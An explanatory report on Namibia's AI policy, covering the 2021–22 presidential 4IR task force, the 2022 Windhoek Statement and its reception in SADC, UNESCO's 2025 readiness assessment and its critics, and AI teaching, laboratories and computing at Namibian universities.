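# Namibia's AI policy: the Windhoek Statement, UNESCO's readiness assessment and the UN Pact for the Future

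## How did Namibia begin making AI policy, and what does the Windhoek Statement say?

Namibia is a country of about three million people on the Atlantic coast of southern Africa. It has few specialists in artificial intelligence (AI) and no AI law, yet it has been visibly active in AI diplomacy since 2021. A presidential task force studied the country's readiness for new technology in 2021 and 2022. In September 2022 the capital, Windhoek, hosted the forum that adopted the Windhoek Statement on Artificial Intelligence in Southern Africa. The country later underwent an AI readiness assessment using a method from UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. Namibia's and Germany's ambassadors to the UN in New York led the negotiation of the Pact for the Future, which member states adopted in September 2024.

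Namibia began this work from a weak position. Its people live scattered over some 825,000 square kilometres, so each kilometre of cable or power line serves few customers. The wider region is not much better off. Elias Magosi, executive secretary of the Southern African Development Community (SADC), a 16-member intergovernmental organisation, put regional internet penetration at 57.2%, 4G coverage at 79.2% and access to electricity at 60%, according to SAnews' *SADC Executive Secretary highlights regional progress, challenges at Council of Ministers meeting* (2026). The gap between internet penetration and 4G coverage suggests that many people live within reach of a signal but stay offline, presumably because they lack money, a device or the skills. The Media Institute of Southern Africa's *AI Report on Southern Africa* reproduces a ranking of governments' readiness for AI by the consultancy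 Oxford Insights. Namibia ranks 125th of 181 countries, behind South Africa (77th) and Botswana (110th) and ahead of Zambia (143rd) and Zimbabwe (151st).

Much of the region's AI policy refers back to the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (the UNESCO Recommendation from here on), which UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2021. Two years earlier, they had asked for an international standard "in the form of a recommendation", according to the preamble of UNESCO (2021). Unlike a UNESCO convention, which binds the states that ratify it, a recommendation needs no ratification. Governments agree to put it before their own authorities and to report on what they have done, but they decide for themselves which laws to pass. The UNESCO Recommendation also says that dealing with AI's risks "should not hamper innovation and development", which suits governments that are mainly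 worried about having too little AI.

Several government bodies share responsibility for digital policy in Namibia. *African Strategies for Tapping into Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, by CIPIT, a technology-law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, sets out their roles. The Ministry of Information and Communication Technology carries out digital policy and oversees the telecoms regulator. A single ministry now covers education and innovation, but in 2022 there was still a separate Ministry of Higher Education, Technology and Innovation, which hosted the Windhoek forum. The National Commission on Research, Science and Technology (NCRST) regulates science and technology, and the Office of the Prime Minister manages the government's own computing and data. CIPIT describes unclear mandates, overlapping duties and weak coordination among these bodies, with a risk of duplicated work.

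### The task force on the fourth industrial revolution

On 1 July 2021, President Hage Geingob appointed the eight-member Task Force on the Fourth Industrial Revolution (the 4IR task force) for one year to carry out Namibia's first study of AI policy and report directly to him. The phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution" comes from Klaus Schwab of the World Economic Forum and covers AI, robotics, blockchain, 3-D printing and other technologies that blur the lines between the physical, digital and biological worlds. Geingob wanted to know whether Namibia's workforce and infrastructure could use these technologies, and which policies and laws would help. Anicia Peters, a computer scientist who later took charge of the NCRST, chaired the group, whose members included Dino Balloti and Tshilidzi Marwala, an AI researcher who then headed the University of Johannesburg.

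AI was therefore one item on a long list, though the members called it the dominant one. In *4IR as an Enabler of Green and Inclusive Industrialisation* (2022), the Namibia 4IR Task Force reasoned that AI needs large amounts of data, which comes from connected devices, so the supporting technologies must be in place before AI can do much. This explains why they wrote so much about power lines, schools and cables. They also observed that Namibians with smartphones already use AI without noticing. That is slightly at odds with their reasoning, which was mostly about building AI, because a country can use AI long before it can build any.

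The members split the work into six streams: infrastructure and data, the future of work, industry and start-ups, law and governance, research, and core technologies. They consulted more than 160 organisations and 660 people through focus groups and interviews, and ran an online survey that drew 514 responses, 319 of them from companies. In June 2022, about 400 delegates, including the president, discussed the preliminary results at a two-day conference.

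The comparison with other countries uses a World Economic Forum framework that rates how ready an economy is for advanced manufacturing, with two scores out of ten. The first, for the "structure of production", combines the complexity of a country's exports (60% of the weight) with the scale of its manufacturing (40%). Namibia scored 3.9 for complexity and 1.6 for scale, which gives 3.0 overall. The second score covers the "drivers of production", meaning skills, technology, trade, institutions, demand and natural resources, and Namibia received 3.9. Institutions scored highest, at 5.3, because of the rule of law and relatively low perceived corruption. Skills scored 3.6, and Namibia ranked last among the African countries in the comparison on the supply of scientists, engineers and people with advanced digital skills.

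Overall, the task force ranked Namibia below South Africa, Botswana, Mauritius, Morocco and Tunisia, and above seven other countries, including Kenya and Nigeria. This ranking deserves little weight. The other countries' scores use data from 2018 and Namibia's use data from 2022, as the task force's members pointed out. An online survey also misses people without an internet connection, who matter most in a readiness study. The finding on skills is more reliable because it agrees with the education statistics, in which Namibia also had the region's lowest score for graduates in information technology.

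The task force's members themselves complained about poor data. When Peters gave Geingob the interim report in November 2021, she told him that "the country does not have accurate data", with records scattered across separate government and private systems, according to New Era's *Unreliable data challenges 4IR task force*. Electricity figures support her complaint. That month, the consultant Detlof von Oertzen told a workshop on electrification policy that 71% of urban and 19% of rural households had electricity, or about 45% of the country. The task force's final report, in August 2022, gives 56% of the population and about a third of rural people. Counting people instead of households may partly explain the eleven-point gap, but access to electricity is one of the first figures anyone planning a digital economy would look up.

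Out of this came 13 recommendations, each with a proposed owner. The ones that bear most on AI are these:

| Recommendation | Proposed owners |
|---|---|
| A national 4IR commission, to write a strategy and oversee it | Office of the President |
| Education reform, to close the skills gap | The ministries for schools, higher education and youth |
| A national data centre | Office of the Prime Minister, Namibia Statistics Agency |
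| A review of outdated laws and gaps in the law | Ministry of Justice, National Assembly |
| More money for technology, and fewer barriers to trade, above all online trade | The investment board, the trade and finance ministries, the planning commission |
| A national AI institute, for adoption and ethical applications | Office of the Prime Minister, the higher education and ICT ministries, NCRST |

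Peters argued that a data centre would let Namibia "take control and ownership of our own data", make its own forecasts and base decisions on them. The AI institute would then use this data for government, companies and universities. The members also wanted more tax incentives and easier cross-border payments. Peters proposed incentives for multinational companies to move research to Namibia, "because in Namibia, there is nothing going on". New Era's *National policy changes needed to harness 4IR* reports that when she presented the final report, she again listed the lack of advanced digital skills first among the problems, followed by a lack of capital and of knowledge about what the technology could do.

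The table also suggests that the recommendations might be hard to implement. The AI institute has four proposed owners, three of them among the bodies whose overlapping duties CIPIT would later describe, and the commission that was supposed to coordinate everyone did not yet exist. The task force wrote that the people it consulted commonly feared that nobody would carry out the recommendations. In March 2025, two and a half years after the report, the Office of the Prime Minister was still urging that they be carried out.

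### The Windhoek forum and its statement

The regional effort began while the national one was finishing. In August 2022 Itah Kandjii-Murangi, the minister of higher education, technology and innovation, signed a host agreement with UNESCO's representative in Namibia, Djaffar Moussa-Elkadhum, for the UNESCO Southern Africa sub-Regional Forum on Artificial Intelligence (the Windhoek forum), which took place on 7–9 September 2022. According to Petrus's *Namibia to host artificial intelligence forum*, Moussa-Elkadhum called it the first of its kind, and the organisers hoped it would lead to a southern African framework on AI. New Era's *Forum to interrogate ethical artificial intelligence* reports that the organisers also timed it to inform the work of the 4IR task force, so that national debates could draw on regional expertise.

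UNESCO had its own reasons for wanting the forum. In November 2021 its members had approved a strategy for Africa that included a programme on new technologies, part of which was carrying out the UNESCO Recommendation. The forum let UNESCO present the Recommendation to the nine countries of its southern African sub-region, with other SADC members as observers. The theme was "Towards a sustainable development-oriented and ethical use of artificial intelligence".

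Ministers, officials, AI experts, business leaders and civil society groups attended. Kandjii-Murangi told them that societies would accept AI only if it offered tangible answers to problems such as youth unemployment and food shortages. She asked whether the region was using AI "that embeds untoward biases and inequities", as quoted in Namibia Economist's *Kandjii-Murangi says Africa should look at how AI can power blue, green*. She also said poorer countries face a dilemma because they have to catch up in using technology while trying to close the gap in developing it.

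Seven governments accepted the resulting text, the Windhoek Statement: Botswana, Malawi, Mozambique, Namibia, South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe. The list does not include Eswatini and Lesotho, the other two of UNESCO's nine countries.

The governments recommended that countries update their legislation and, in particular, pass data protection acts that cover personal data in the development and use of AI. When CIPIT wrote about Namibia, the country had only a data protection bill, from 2023. The bill would give people a means of redress if an automated system profiled them or treated them unfairly. Without it, no specific rules govern how a hospital or ministry feeds personal records into an AI system.

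The statement's approach to data governance goes beyond privacy. The governments wanted data rules, and an AI sector around them, that reflect local values and conditions. Journalists at a meeting in Bulawayo, whose views MISA collected, expressed the practical worry behind this when they doubted that tools trained mostly on Western data could cope with the social and political divisions of African countries. Better local data would help, but a country has to collect it first, so the Windhoek Statement faces the problem that Peters had raised with Geingob.

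The Windhoek Statement's requests on connectivity and skills are close to the task force's. The governments urged investment to close gaps in connectivity, innovation hubs where people can learn AI skills, and stronger teaching of science, technology, engineering, the arts and mathematics. They also wanted more inclusive participation, so that the people who build the technology know the places where it will be used. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy has explicit provisions for women and girls. After reading the Windhoek Statement and the task force's report, CIPIT thought it remained to be seen whether Namibia would adopt anything as specific.

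The seven governments' most distinctive request was for a southern African framework to coordinate how they carry out the UNESCO Recommendation, since no country could meet that request alone. According to MISA, they and Mauritius agreed to send the text to SADC's education and science ministers for discussion and acceptance in 2023.

The Windhoek Statement creates no legal duty. The ministers who met in Windhoek were responsible for communication, digital technology and higher education, so they could not have promised much money or legislation, which finance ministries and parliaments control. They could agree on a list for officials to cite when asking for a meeting, a grant or a place on an agenda. There is some evidence that officials used it this way. In 2023 Namibian speakers met to discuss how to put the UNESCO Recommendation into practice, and the broadcaster NBC Namibia presented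 that meeting as a follow-up to the Windhoek Statement.

A binding treaty would not obviously have done better. SADC has a protocol on the free movement of people that needs 11 ratifications to take effect. By August 2026 it had seven, more than twenty years after SADC leaders first approved it. A non-binding text doesn't have to wait for ratification, though countries and institutions may not build on it.

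### What SADC did with the statement

SADC's education and science ministers considered the matter in Kinshasa on 23 June 2023. SADC (2023) reports that they "endorsed" UNESCO's recommendations on open science. On AI, it reports only that they "commended" UNESCO and Namibia for organising the forum, and then briefly summarises the statement. The seven governments had asked for acceptance. South Africa, the region's largest economy and one of the seven, is not on the list of countries present.

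The ministers did take a more substantive decision, which became public in a later speech to the region's parliamentarians by Judith Kateera, a deputy executive secretary of SADC. *Solidarity Statement* (Kateera, 2025) quotes it as "Decision 6". It directed the SADC Secretariat to work with UNESCO and regional experts on regional guidelines on AI ethics and a regional programme of action. Donors and private companies were to support the programme. Kateera said the work had begun by June 2025. She also reported that six countries had been through UNESCO's readiness assessment, namely Namibia and the rest of the Windhoek seven except Zambia.

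In the same speech, Kateera also announced a SADC model policy and regulatory framework for AI. A model policy is a template that each member state can adopt, adapt or ignore, in the hope that neighbours end up with compatible rules. This appeals to small countries because a company is more likely to comply with one set of rules for a whole region than with separate rules for a market of three million people. The model policy would also come close to the coordination framework that the governments had called for in Windhoek.

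Progress has been slow. In June 2025 the Secretariat was, in Kateera's words, "planning to embark on" the work. A year later, *Sadc develops regional AI strategy* (Daily News, 2026) reported that SADC "has begun developing" a regional AI strategy and regulatory framework, and Malawi's ICT ministry described the project in the same terms in ITWeb Africa's *Southern Africa advances AI governance*. The project had earlier been called a "model policy", and it is hard to tell whether "strategy" reflects a change of plan or loose wording. A meeting of ICT and transport ministers in Bulawayo on 26 June 2026 prompted both reports. SADC's own account of the meeting (2026) lists the responsible adoption of AI among the topics but does not report that the ministers approved any AI text. No finished version appears to have come out by early December 2026, more than four years after the Windhoek forum.

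Part of the trouble may be that SADC, like Namibia but on a larger scale, has overlapping projects run by too many bodies. Its Council of Ministers approved a digital transformation strategy in August 2023 that includes AI pilot projects. In July 2024 the Secretariat advertised for a consultant to draft a regional strategy on the fourth industrial revolution (SADC, *Request for Expression of Interest*, 2024). The SADC Parliamentary Forum, a separate body of legislators, has a draft model law on AI, and participants at its 2025 symposium encouraged it to finish the law, according to ZBC News' *SADC PF Symposium urges region to embrace AI with responsible regulation*.

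UNESCO repeated the Windhoek format in Nairobi on 24–26 June 2024, when it held a forum for eastern Africa with the Kenyan government. Ministers there adopted the Nairobi Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies (GCED Clearinghouse, *UNESCO-Eastern Africa Sub-Regional Forum on Artificial Intelligence*). UNESCO (2024) describes the Nairobi forum as a continuation of the one in Namibia. The central request was also similar to Windhoek's. It was for an East African mechanism to coordinate work on the UNESCO Recommendation and on the findings of the readiness assessments.

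Individual governments have meanwhile moved ahead of the region. Zimbabwe's cabinet approved a national AI charter, a set of ethical principles, in November 2026, according to *Zimbabwe’s Cabinet Approves National AI Charter* (Whitehead, 2026). Zambia already has a national AI policy. South Africa published a draft in April 2026 and withdrew it within weeks, and the new version should reach the cabinet by March 2027, according to *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026). All three countries accepted the Windhoek Statement, but there is little basis for crediting it with their policies. In its July 2024 AI strategy, the African Union also called on every member state to act, and DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) connects the South African draft with that call rather than the one from Windhoek.

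## What did UNESCO's assessment find, and what has the government done since?

While SADC was deciding what to do with the Windhoek Statement, Namibia carried out its own readiness assessment. The UNESCO Recommendation had committed UNESCO to developing a method for such assessments, because some governments were much less prepared than others to apply it. The Namibian report came out in August 2025. Few of its findings were surprising, which became the main complaint against it.

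### How a readiness assessment works

The assessment is a long questionnaire. UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) divides the questions into five dimensions: law and regulation, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technology and infrastructure. Some answers are numbers, such as the share of people with electricity or the distance in kilometres to the nearest data centre. Others are judgements. If a country has an AI strategy, for example, the assessors have to find out whether it comes with a budget, a plan for carrying it out and a way to monitor progress.

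An independent consultant or research organisation carries out the assessment in each country, with help from a national team of officials, academics, business people, civil society groups and UNESCO staff. UNESCO first tries to win the support of senior politicians, because the team needs data from ministries. It then trains the team, which may meet again midway to deal with missing information. Towards the end, a wider group comments on a draft. The final country report includes a roadmap, and a government can ask for another assessment later to measure its progress.

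UNESCO uses the assessment to find out what a country lacks and what help to offer it, so the natural result is a list of recommendations. UNESCO sets no pass mark and does not aim to rank countries. A ranking would be unreliable anyway, because a team may leave some questions unanswered and may use local data that can't be compared with other countries' data.

UNESCO's assessment doesn't give Namibia a single overall score. Informanté reports a score of 33.28 on Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index, in which Namibia ranked 125th. It is unclear which edition the score comes from, so the two figures can't show whether Namibia is improving, and even a better score wouldn't show which law the government should write first.

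One weakness of UNESCO's method is that the people being assessed help carry out the assessment. The NCRST, which leads Namibia's AI work, produced the report with UNESCO. That probably made it easier to get data from ministries, but it also gave the NCRST a stake in the conclusions, because a finding that Namibia needs more coordination and a new institute implies that the NCRST needs a larger role.

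Namibia's assessment took about two years. Terblanché's *Namibia will focus on ethical AI development under UNESCO's guidance* reports that more than 80 people attended the 2023 meeting on applying the UNESCO Recommendation. Alfred van Kent, the senior official in the higher education ministry, complained that foreign developers often know little about Namibian cultures and languages. Ndhikwa reports that people also feared losing jobs to AI in a country where unemployment was already high.

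Japan paid for the assessment through a trust fund at UNESCO, as part of a pilot in southern and eastern Africa. The survey was under way by April 2024 (Kadhila, *UNESCO AI Readiness Assessment underway in Namibia*, 2024). Anicia Peters, who by then headed the NCRST, presented the report at a UNESCO forum in Bangkok on 24–27 June 2025 (Future Media News, *National Commission on Research, Science and Technology presents AI readiness*, 2025). The report was launched in Windhoek on 11 August.

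### What the assessors found

The starkest findings were legal. Namibia had no AI strategy, no AI-specific law and no clear structure for governing AI. Simeon Hamukoshi, who coordinates strategic projects at the NCRST, said at the launch that the country had no formal regulatory framework for AI, according to NAMPA's *NCRST Readiness Assessment Report reveals lack of AI regulatory framework* (2025). The assessors also found the overlapping mandates that CIPIT describes and a shortage of AI expertise among the policymakers who would have to write the rules.

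The Namibian Broadcasting Corporation highlighted another gap, the lack of procurement laws for AI. This gap may matter more than it sounds, because a government that buys most of its AI from abroad has little influence over how companies build it but can refuse to sign a contract. Procurement rules could require a supplier to test a system on Namibian data, for example, or to explain how it reaches a decision about a welfare claim. Without such rules, each ministry has to negotiate its own terms with companies that know far more about the product.

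Parliament had already passed an Access to Information Act in 2022, and the government had drafted bills on data protection and cybercrime. In the assessment's foreword, Lidia Brito, a senior UNESCO official, pointed out that Namibia was planning to digitise public services that rely on personal data while it had no law to protect privacy (van der Walt, *Namibia lacks policy, infrastructure to be AI-ready*). The assessors called for AI legislation to protect privacy and free expression and to prevent discrimination, and for rigorous testing of AI systems in critical infrastructure.

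On society and culture, the assessors found gaps in access by gender, income, geography and disability. Delivering education minister Sanet Steenkamp's launch speech, her deputy Dino Balloti said that public awareness of AI was also low and that the media and civil society had little capacity to engage with it critically. Informanté reports that 73% of Namibian journalists use AI chatbots for reporting and fact-checking. Both claims can be true, because a reporter can use a chatbot every day without knowing what to ask a ministry that has bought an AI system. The assessors also suggested updating the National Gender Policy for the digital age and including indigenous languages in AI plans.

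In 2023, 1,311 of Namibia's 2,004 schools (65.4%) had an internet connection, according to *Building artificial intelligence readiness through coordination and collaboration* (Peters, Hamukoshi and Van Rooyen, 2026). The figure doesn't cover connection speed or whether pupils have computers to use.

The evidence on research is weaker. Peters and colleagues, all of whom work at the NCRST, cite a list of grants from the assessment as proof of Namibia's commitment to AI. One grant supports a project on food security and emerging technologies at NUST, and another, worth more than N$1 million, is for processing and selling indigenous food products. It is hard to tell from the descriptions how much AI these projects involve, if any.

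Accounts of the economic findings differ. Gaiseb's *Namibia assesses AI readiness* describes private-sector involvement as promising, while Shalihaxwe's *AI readiness stalled by policy shortfall* reports that the minister called it "nascent" in a speech. The second description is probably more accurate, since the minister went on to ask for support for AI start-ups and for partnerships between government and business. Balloti also said that government investment was lacking.

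The assessors named nine priority sectors for AI: food security, water, energy, health, education, climate change, mining, security and logistics. They added broadcasting and tourism as promising. These sectors cover much of what a government does, so the list is little help to an official choosing between two projects. The NCRST's shorter list has health, agriculture, water and energy, with green hydrogen as a further opportunity.

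The infrastructure problems were rural broadband, affordable access and devices. Peters and colleagues put 3G coverage at 92.7% and internet use at 64.4% of the population, a gap similar to that in the wider region. They regard rural electricity as the more basic problem. They also list a lack of curated data, meaning data cleaned and organised well enough for an AI system to use. The government already had some work to build on, including an open data portal at the statistics agency and projects in e-health and electronic procurement.

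Hamukoshi nevertheless told the launch audience that Namibia was "almost ready for AI", in Gaiseb's paraphrase. The method has no pass mark, so nobody can disprove this, but it is an odd summary of an assessment that found no strategy, no specific law, few experts and a third of schools offline.

### Did the assessment repeat the task force's work?

Three days after the launch, Lameck Mbangula Amugongo, a Namibian AI specialist working in Europe, published a critique of the report, *AI is more than a readiness assessment report* (Amugongo, 2025). He had spoken at the 2023 meeting as a NUST lecturer, arguing for compulsory coding lessons. He called the effort commendable but said that it offered little new and that many of the recommendations had been on the country's to-do list since the 4IR task force.

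Setting the main recommendations side by side shows how far he was right:

| Subject | 4IR task force (2022) | Readiness assessment (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | A national 4IR commission, to write a strategy and oversee it | A national AI strategy and an advisory council drawn from several sectors |
| Institute | A national AI institute | A national responsible AI institute |
| Skills | Education reform | Digital literacy, and ethics in the curriculum |
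| Law | A review of outdated laws and gaps in the law | AI-specific laws, with safeguards for privacy and free expression |
| Infrastructure | A national data centre, and a faster review of the 5G rollout | Broadband, data centres, cheaper internet access and more devices |
| Business | More money for technology, and fewer barriers to trade | Support for AI start-ups, and partnerships with companies |
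| Society and culture | None among the recommendations that bear most on AI | Awareness campaigns, an updated gender policy, and indigenous languages |

Six of the seven rows match closely. The assessment is more specific about AI law and adds the material on gender, language and public awareness. The task force had been more concrete in places. According to Namibian Sun's *4IR task force urges tax reviews*, it wanted a review of taxes and customs duties on ICT equipment, which a finance ministry can act on, while the assessment's "cheaper internet access" doesn't specify a method.

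The overlap arises because Peters led both efforts and Balloti is listed as a member of the task force. The method also encourages repetition, because assessors can take many of the numbers from public databases. Peters had described most of the problems almost a year before the launch. In September 2024 she listed skills, data centres, energy, telecommunications, funding and "data poverty" among the obstacles to AI in Namibia, according to The Brief's *Namibia’s AI progress hindered by skills shortage, infrastructure deficits, regulatory gaps* (2024).

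Repeating a recommendation is reasonable if nobody has acted on it, and the government's record supports Amugongo's case more than the table does. In September 2022, President Geingob told the UN General Assembly that the government was already developing a national 4IR strategy, as The Brief (2022) reported. In March 2025, the Office of the Prime Minister was still urging action, according to The Brief's *OPM urges implementation of 4IR Task Force recommendations* (2025). Five months later, a second report recommended a strategy.

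Some of Amugongo's other arguments are weaker. He points out that OpenAI built ChatGPT without first doing a readiness assessment, but OpenAI is a very well-funded company that can hire top engineers, and it doesn't have to connect rural schools or pass a privacy law. He also proposes spending the assessment money on electricity and computer labs for 14 rural schools a year, or 70 in five years. This would help those pupils, but 70 schools is only about a tenth of the number that were offline in 2023. And since Japan paid for the assessment as part of a UNESCO pilot, the Namibian government could not simply have spent the money on schools.

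Amugongo also objects that the report mixes up AI policy with general digital policy, especially data protection. He notes that the United States leads in AI without a federal data protection law. UNESCO's questionnaire includes data protection because AI systems often run on personal data. A privacy act would not settle who is responsible when a diagnostic tool makes a mistake, but the assessors also asked for specific AI rules. The American example shows that a country can develop AI without a data protection law, but it doesn't show that Namibian patients would be safe without one.

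Peters and colleagues argue for the NCRST's slower approach, which they call a "foundation-first strategy". They say AI projects will last only if institutions work together and skilled people, data, infrastructure and money are in place. On this view, time spent on committees and assessments is part of the work. But they concede that Namibia now has to speed up.

The two sides agree more than they seem to, and differ mostly over whether another assessment counts as progress. Amugongo also wants foundations, in the form of electricity and computers in rural schools, and wants the government to pay for them directly. The foundation-first argument applies better to building AI than to using it. A university without data or computers can't do much AI research, but an official with a phone can already paste a confidential letter into a chatbot.

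### What the government has done since the launch

The assessors wanted AI to become part of national planning, and it has. The Sixth National Development Plan, which runs from 2025 to 2031, calls for an AI research centre, a stronger NCRST and AI training for teachers and pupils. The plan came out in July 2025, shortly before the launch, though its drafters may already have known the findings. The ICT ministry's National Digital Strategy 2025–2028 is broader and covers access, digital public services, innovation and digital literacy. Peters and colleagues treat both documents as preparation for an AI strategy.

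The NCRST has also set up an Artificial Intelligence Working Group, with members from several sectors, which contributed to the assessment and is developing the AI strategy. Separate technical committees under it advise on research, on data and high-performance computing, and on skills. The group looks a lot like the advisory council that the assessors recommended, though it is unclear whether the government considers it to be that council. A working group inside the NCRST can bring experts together, but it can't order a ministry to share data or give up a responsibility, so it may not do much to reduce the overlap in mandates.

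Progress on legislation has been slower. The 2023 data protection bill was still a draft at the 2025 launch, and Steenkamp described the cybercrime bill as "forthcoming", according to van der Walt. Early in 2026, Peters and colleagues still listed completing data protection and cybersecurity legislation among the country's next steps. CIPIT urges the government to pass both bills and close gaps in the Communications Act. It also wants the data protection law to fit the African Union's framework on moving data across borders.

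The clearest result so far is the National Artificial Intelligence Institute, which the NCRST opened on 23 September 2026, four years after the task force proposed one. *Namibia Opens National AI Institute Built Around Four Gaps* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the NCRST organised it around four gaps from the assessment. These are probably the four persistent problems that van der Walt lists from the report: the lack of a regulatory framework, limited expertise, poor infrastructure and low public awareness. An institute can train people and explain AI to the public. It has much less power over regulation and infrastructure, because parliament makes the laws and other bodies fund the power lines and cables. Amugongo had supported the idea on the condition that the institute's head had technical expertise and a research record in AI.

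In October 2026 the Cabinet told the ICT ministry and the prime minister's office to write an internal policy on how civil servants should use AI, according to *Govt AI policy in the works to guide civil servants* (Shiimi, 2026). The policy is more modest than a national strategy, but it may take effect sooner because a government can instruct its own staff without waiting for parliament. It also covers officials' use of chatbots, which the foundation-first approach leaves for later. The ministry and the prime minister's office are a sensible choice for a policy about government offices, but the NCRST is writing the national strategy, so the two documents will need to be consistent.

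As of early December 2026, there is no sign that the government has adopted a national AI strategy or published a draft for comment. At the launch in August 2025, officials said that the strategy would come next. Early in 2026, Peters and colleagues wrote that Namibia "currently lacks a national AI strategy" and that the NCRST was developing one.

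## Who does AI research and teaching in Namibia?

Namibia's universities have started teaching AI without waiting for a national strategy. The Namibia University of Science and Technology (NUST), in Windhoek, leads the way, and the University of Namibia has done some of the early work. NUST's projects range from an open laboratory to a computing cluster that may never go ahead:

| NUST project | Status in early December 2026 |
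|---|---|
| UNESCO Chair on secure high-performance computing | Began in July 2022 with a four-year term |
| High-performance computing facility | Exists |
| AI and Robotics Accelerator, a laboratory | Open since November 2024 |
| Bachelor's and honours degrees in AI | Open to students since early 2026 |
| Solar-powered AI research cluster | Announced only |
| Team for the International Olympiad in AI | In preparation for 2027 |

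### From a single course to a degree

The University of Namibia taught an undergraduate AI course several years before NUST offered a degree in the subject. Shipepe, Uwu-Khaeb and colleagues ran the course with the University of Turku in Finland and a few companies, and describe it in *Towards the Fourth Industrial Revolution in Namibia* (2021). They found very little research on teaching AI in Africa, and thought that African universities faced different challenges from the ones that standard courses in richer countries were designed for. They therefore emphasized creative uses of AI, so that computer science students could see what they might do with it in Namibia.

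The course used a "plug-in campus", a physical extension of one university through which it shares staff and resources with another. The campus was in Finland and the base university in Namibia, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Developing an Undergraduate AI Course for the Global South* (2022). For 12 weeks, students from both countries attended sessions on machine learning, AI ethics and connected devices, and took a free online course on the basics of probability and neural networks. They then built prototypes, including a vertical garden whose sensors warn a farmer when plants need water or nutrients or when there is an intruder, and an electronic flower that teaches colours.

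Some lessons seem less tied to Namibia than the projects do. One session covered sensors that detect problems in how horses move, and another covered non-fungible tokens, which are digital certificates of ownership often attached to art. These topics probably reflect what the partners could teach more than what Namibia needs. But relying on partners for teachers is a sensible adaptation for a country with few AI specialists.

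In January 2026, NUST opened applications for its Bachelor of Artificial Intelligence and an honours degree, which were among 11 new qualifications it announced that month (NUST, 2026). Gaiseb reports in *NUST now offers AI courses* that the university presented itself as the first in the country to offer AI to students, but given the earlier course, this is true only of full degrees. A joint statement by the university and the Bank of Namibia (2024) had already called the two degrees "newly introduced" more than a year before applications opened.

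The bachelor's degree covers core AI concepts and applications in areas such as robotics, health, logistics, climate change and agriculture. According to NUST's *Bachelor of Artificial Intelligence*, applicants need a B in mathematics at the ordinary level of the school-leaving certificate, or an E at the advanced level. This may exclude many pupils from schools with weak mathematics teaching, but students probably need that grounding to learn machine learning. The honours degree adds supervised applied research. According to NUST's *Bachelor of Artificial Intelligence Honors*, people with other bachelor's degrees can enter if they pass an examination, and those from unrelated fields also need professional experience in AI or data science. The honours degree could therefore produce its first graduates well before the new bachelor's students finish.

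NUST's announcements give no enrolment figure for either degree. NUST (2026) reports that it registered about 22,718 students in total for 2026, its highest number so far, after the government began subsidising tuition. Even a popular AI degree will enrol only a small share of them.

From January to June 2026, a much larger group of more than 1,100 students, lecturers and other staff at NUST tried Universal AI, a short, self-paced online course from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Building an AI-ready workforce in Namibia* (Tiernan, 2026) describes a master's student who used the modules while finishing a thesis and a business lecturer who took ideas from them into class. MIT published this account of its own product, and it doesn't include how many participants finished. The pilot has closed, and NUST is looking for a way to keep the course available.

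Other organisations have started offering training. Lazarus (2026), in *Windhoek gets AI academy*, reports that the company V5 Digital opened an academy to help Namibian organisations use AI in their daily work. Whitehead (2026), in *Namibia's NOVA Trains AI Technicians Around a Blunt Statistic*, describes another new institution, NOVA, which trains technicians. The NCRST is running UNESCO-funded projects to bring coding and AI into schools, according to Peters and colleagues.

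### The laboratory and the computers

The AI and Robotics Accelerator opened on NUST's lower campus on 5 November 2024. It has workstations with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculations, and connected devices that students can use to build automated systems. The Bank of Namibia, the country's central bank, paid for it. The joint statement calls the investment "substantial" but gives no sum.

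Namibia's central bank is an unusual sponsor for a robotics laboratory. Its deputy governor, Leonie Dunn, presented the laboratory as a way to train the future workforce. Dunn (2024), in *Keynote Address*, said the bank itself had an AI system that forecasts bad loans up to four quarters ahead, so it presumably needs graduates who can maintain and check such systems. Dunn also promised hands-on experience of quantum computing, blockchain and the metaverse. The equipment listed in the joint statement is much more ordinary, and probably more useful to students learning machine learning.

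NUST runs a more ambitious research and teaching programme under UNESCO's name, the UNESCO Chair on secure high-performance computing, held by Professor Dharm Singh Jat. NUST's *UNESCO Chair on Secure High-performance Computing for Higher Education and Research* lists a supercomputing facility for Namibia and the wider region as the Chair's first objective, followed by a doctoral programme on "smart and secure" environments. NUST's *Research* gives the launch date as 27 July 2022 and lists two doctoral projects, one on secure computing on devices close to the user and the other on using machine learning to predict which start-ups will succeed.

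India paid US$228,563 for the Chair's computing facility, according to NUST's *Training*. That is roughly the price of a single high-end AI server today, so "supercomputing" remains more of an aspiration. In May 2026, iAfrica (2026) still described the Chair as active. A four-year term from the launch would have ended in July, and it is unclear whether UNESCO has extended it.

The performance of the University of Namibia's computer is better documented. In 2016 the university received one rack of a University of Texas machine that had been the world's fifth fastest in 2008. Shapopi, Limbo and Backes (2023), in *Namibia's first high performance computer*, measured the speed of its nodes, the separate server modules that share the work. All 48 nodes together could perform about four trillion calculations per second, but the university ran only 24 and kept the rest as spares, which halves the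 figure. A single modern data-centre GPU is many times faster.

Its users have mostly worked on astronomy, weather and soil rather than AI. The weather service simulated a storm in the north-west that dropped more than 50 mm of rain in under three hours. Shapopi and colleagues also found that the network was a bottleneck. In tests in February 2019, copying one gigabyte from a university in Johannesburg typically took more than 11 minutes. At that speed, a modest 100-gigabyte dataset would take 19 hours. A faster computer would be of limited use to AI researchers if they couldn't get data onto it quickly, though the connection may well have improved since 2019.

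The solar-powered cluster would be a major improvement. Karibu Kwetu, a Namibian solar company, calls it Project Baobab and plans to install eight AMD MI300X GPUs, which have 1.5 terabytes of memory in total, along with a 550-kilowatt solar array and batteries. The data would stay in Namibia. The GPUs could run many of the large models that anyone can download but would be far too few to train a comparable model from scratch.

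The eight GPUs would draw about six kilowatts, and the solar array would generate many times what they need, even after allowing for cooling and the hours of darkness. Either the company expects to add more computers or the project is mainly about the solar technology. The second is plausible because the proposed partners include the Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems in Germany, which wants to demonstrate solar cells that use tiny lenses to concentrate sunlight.

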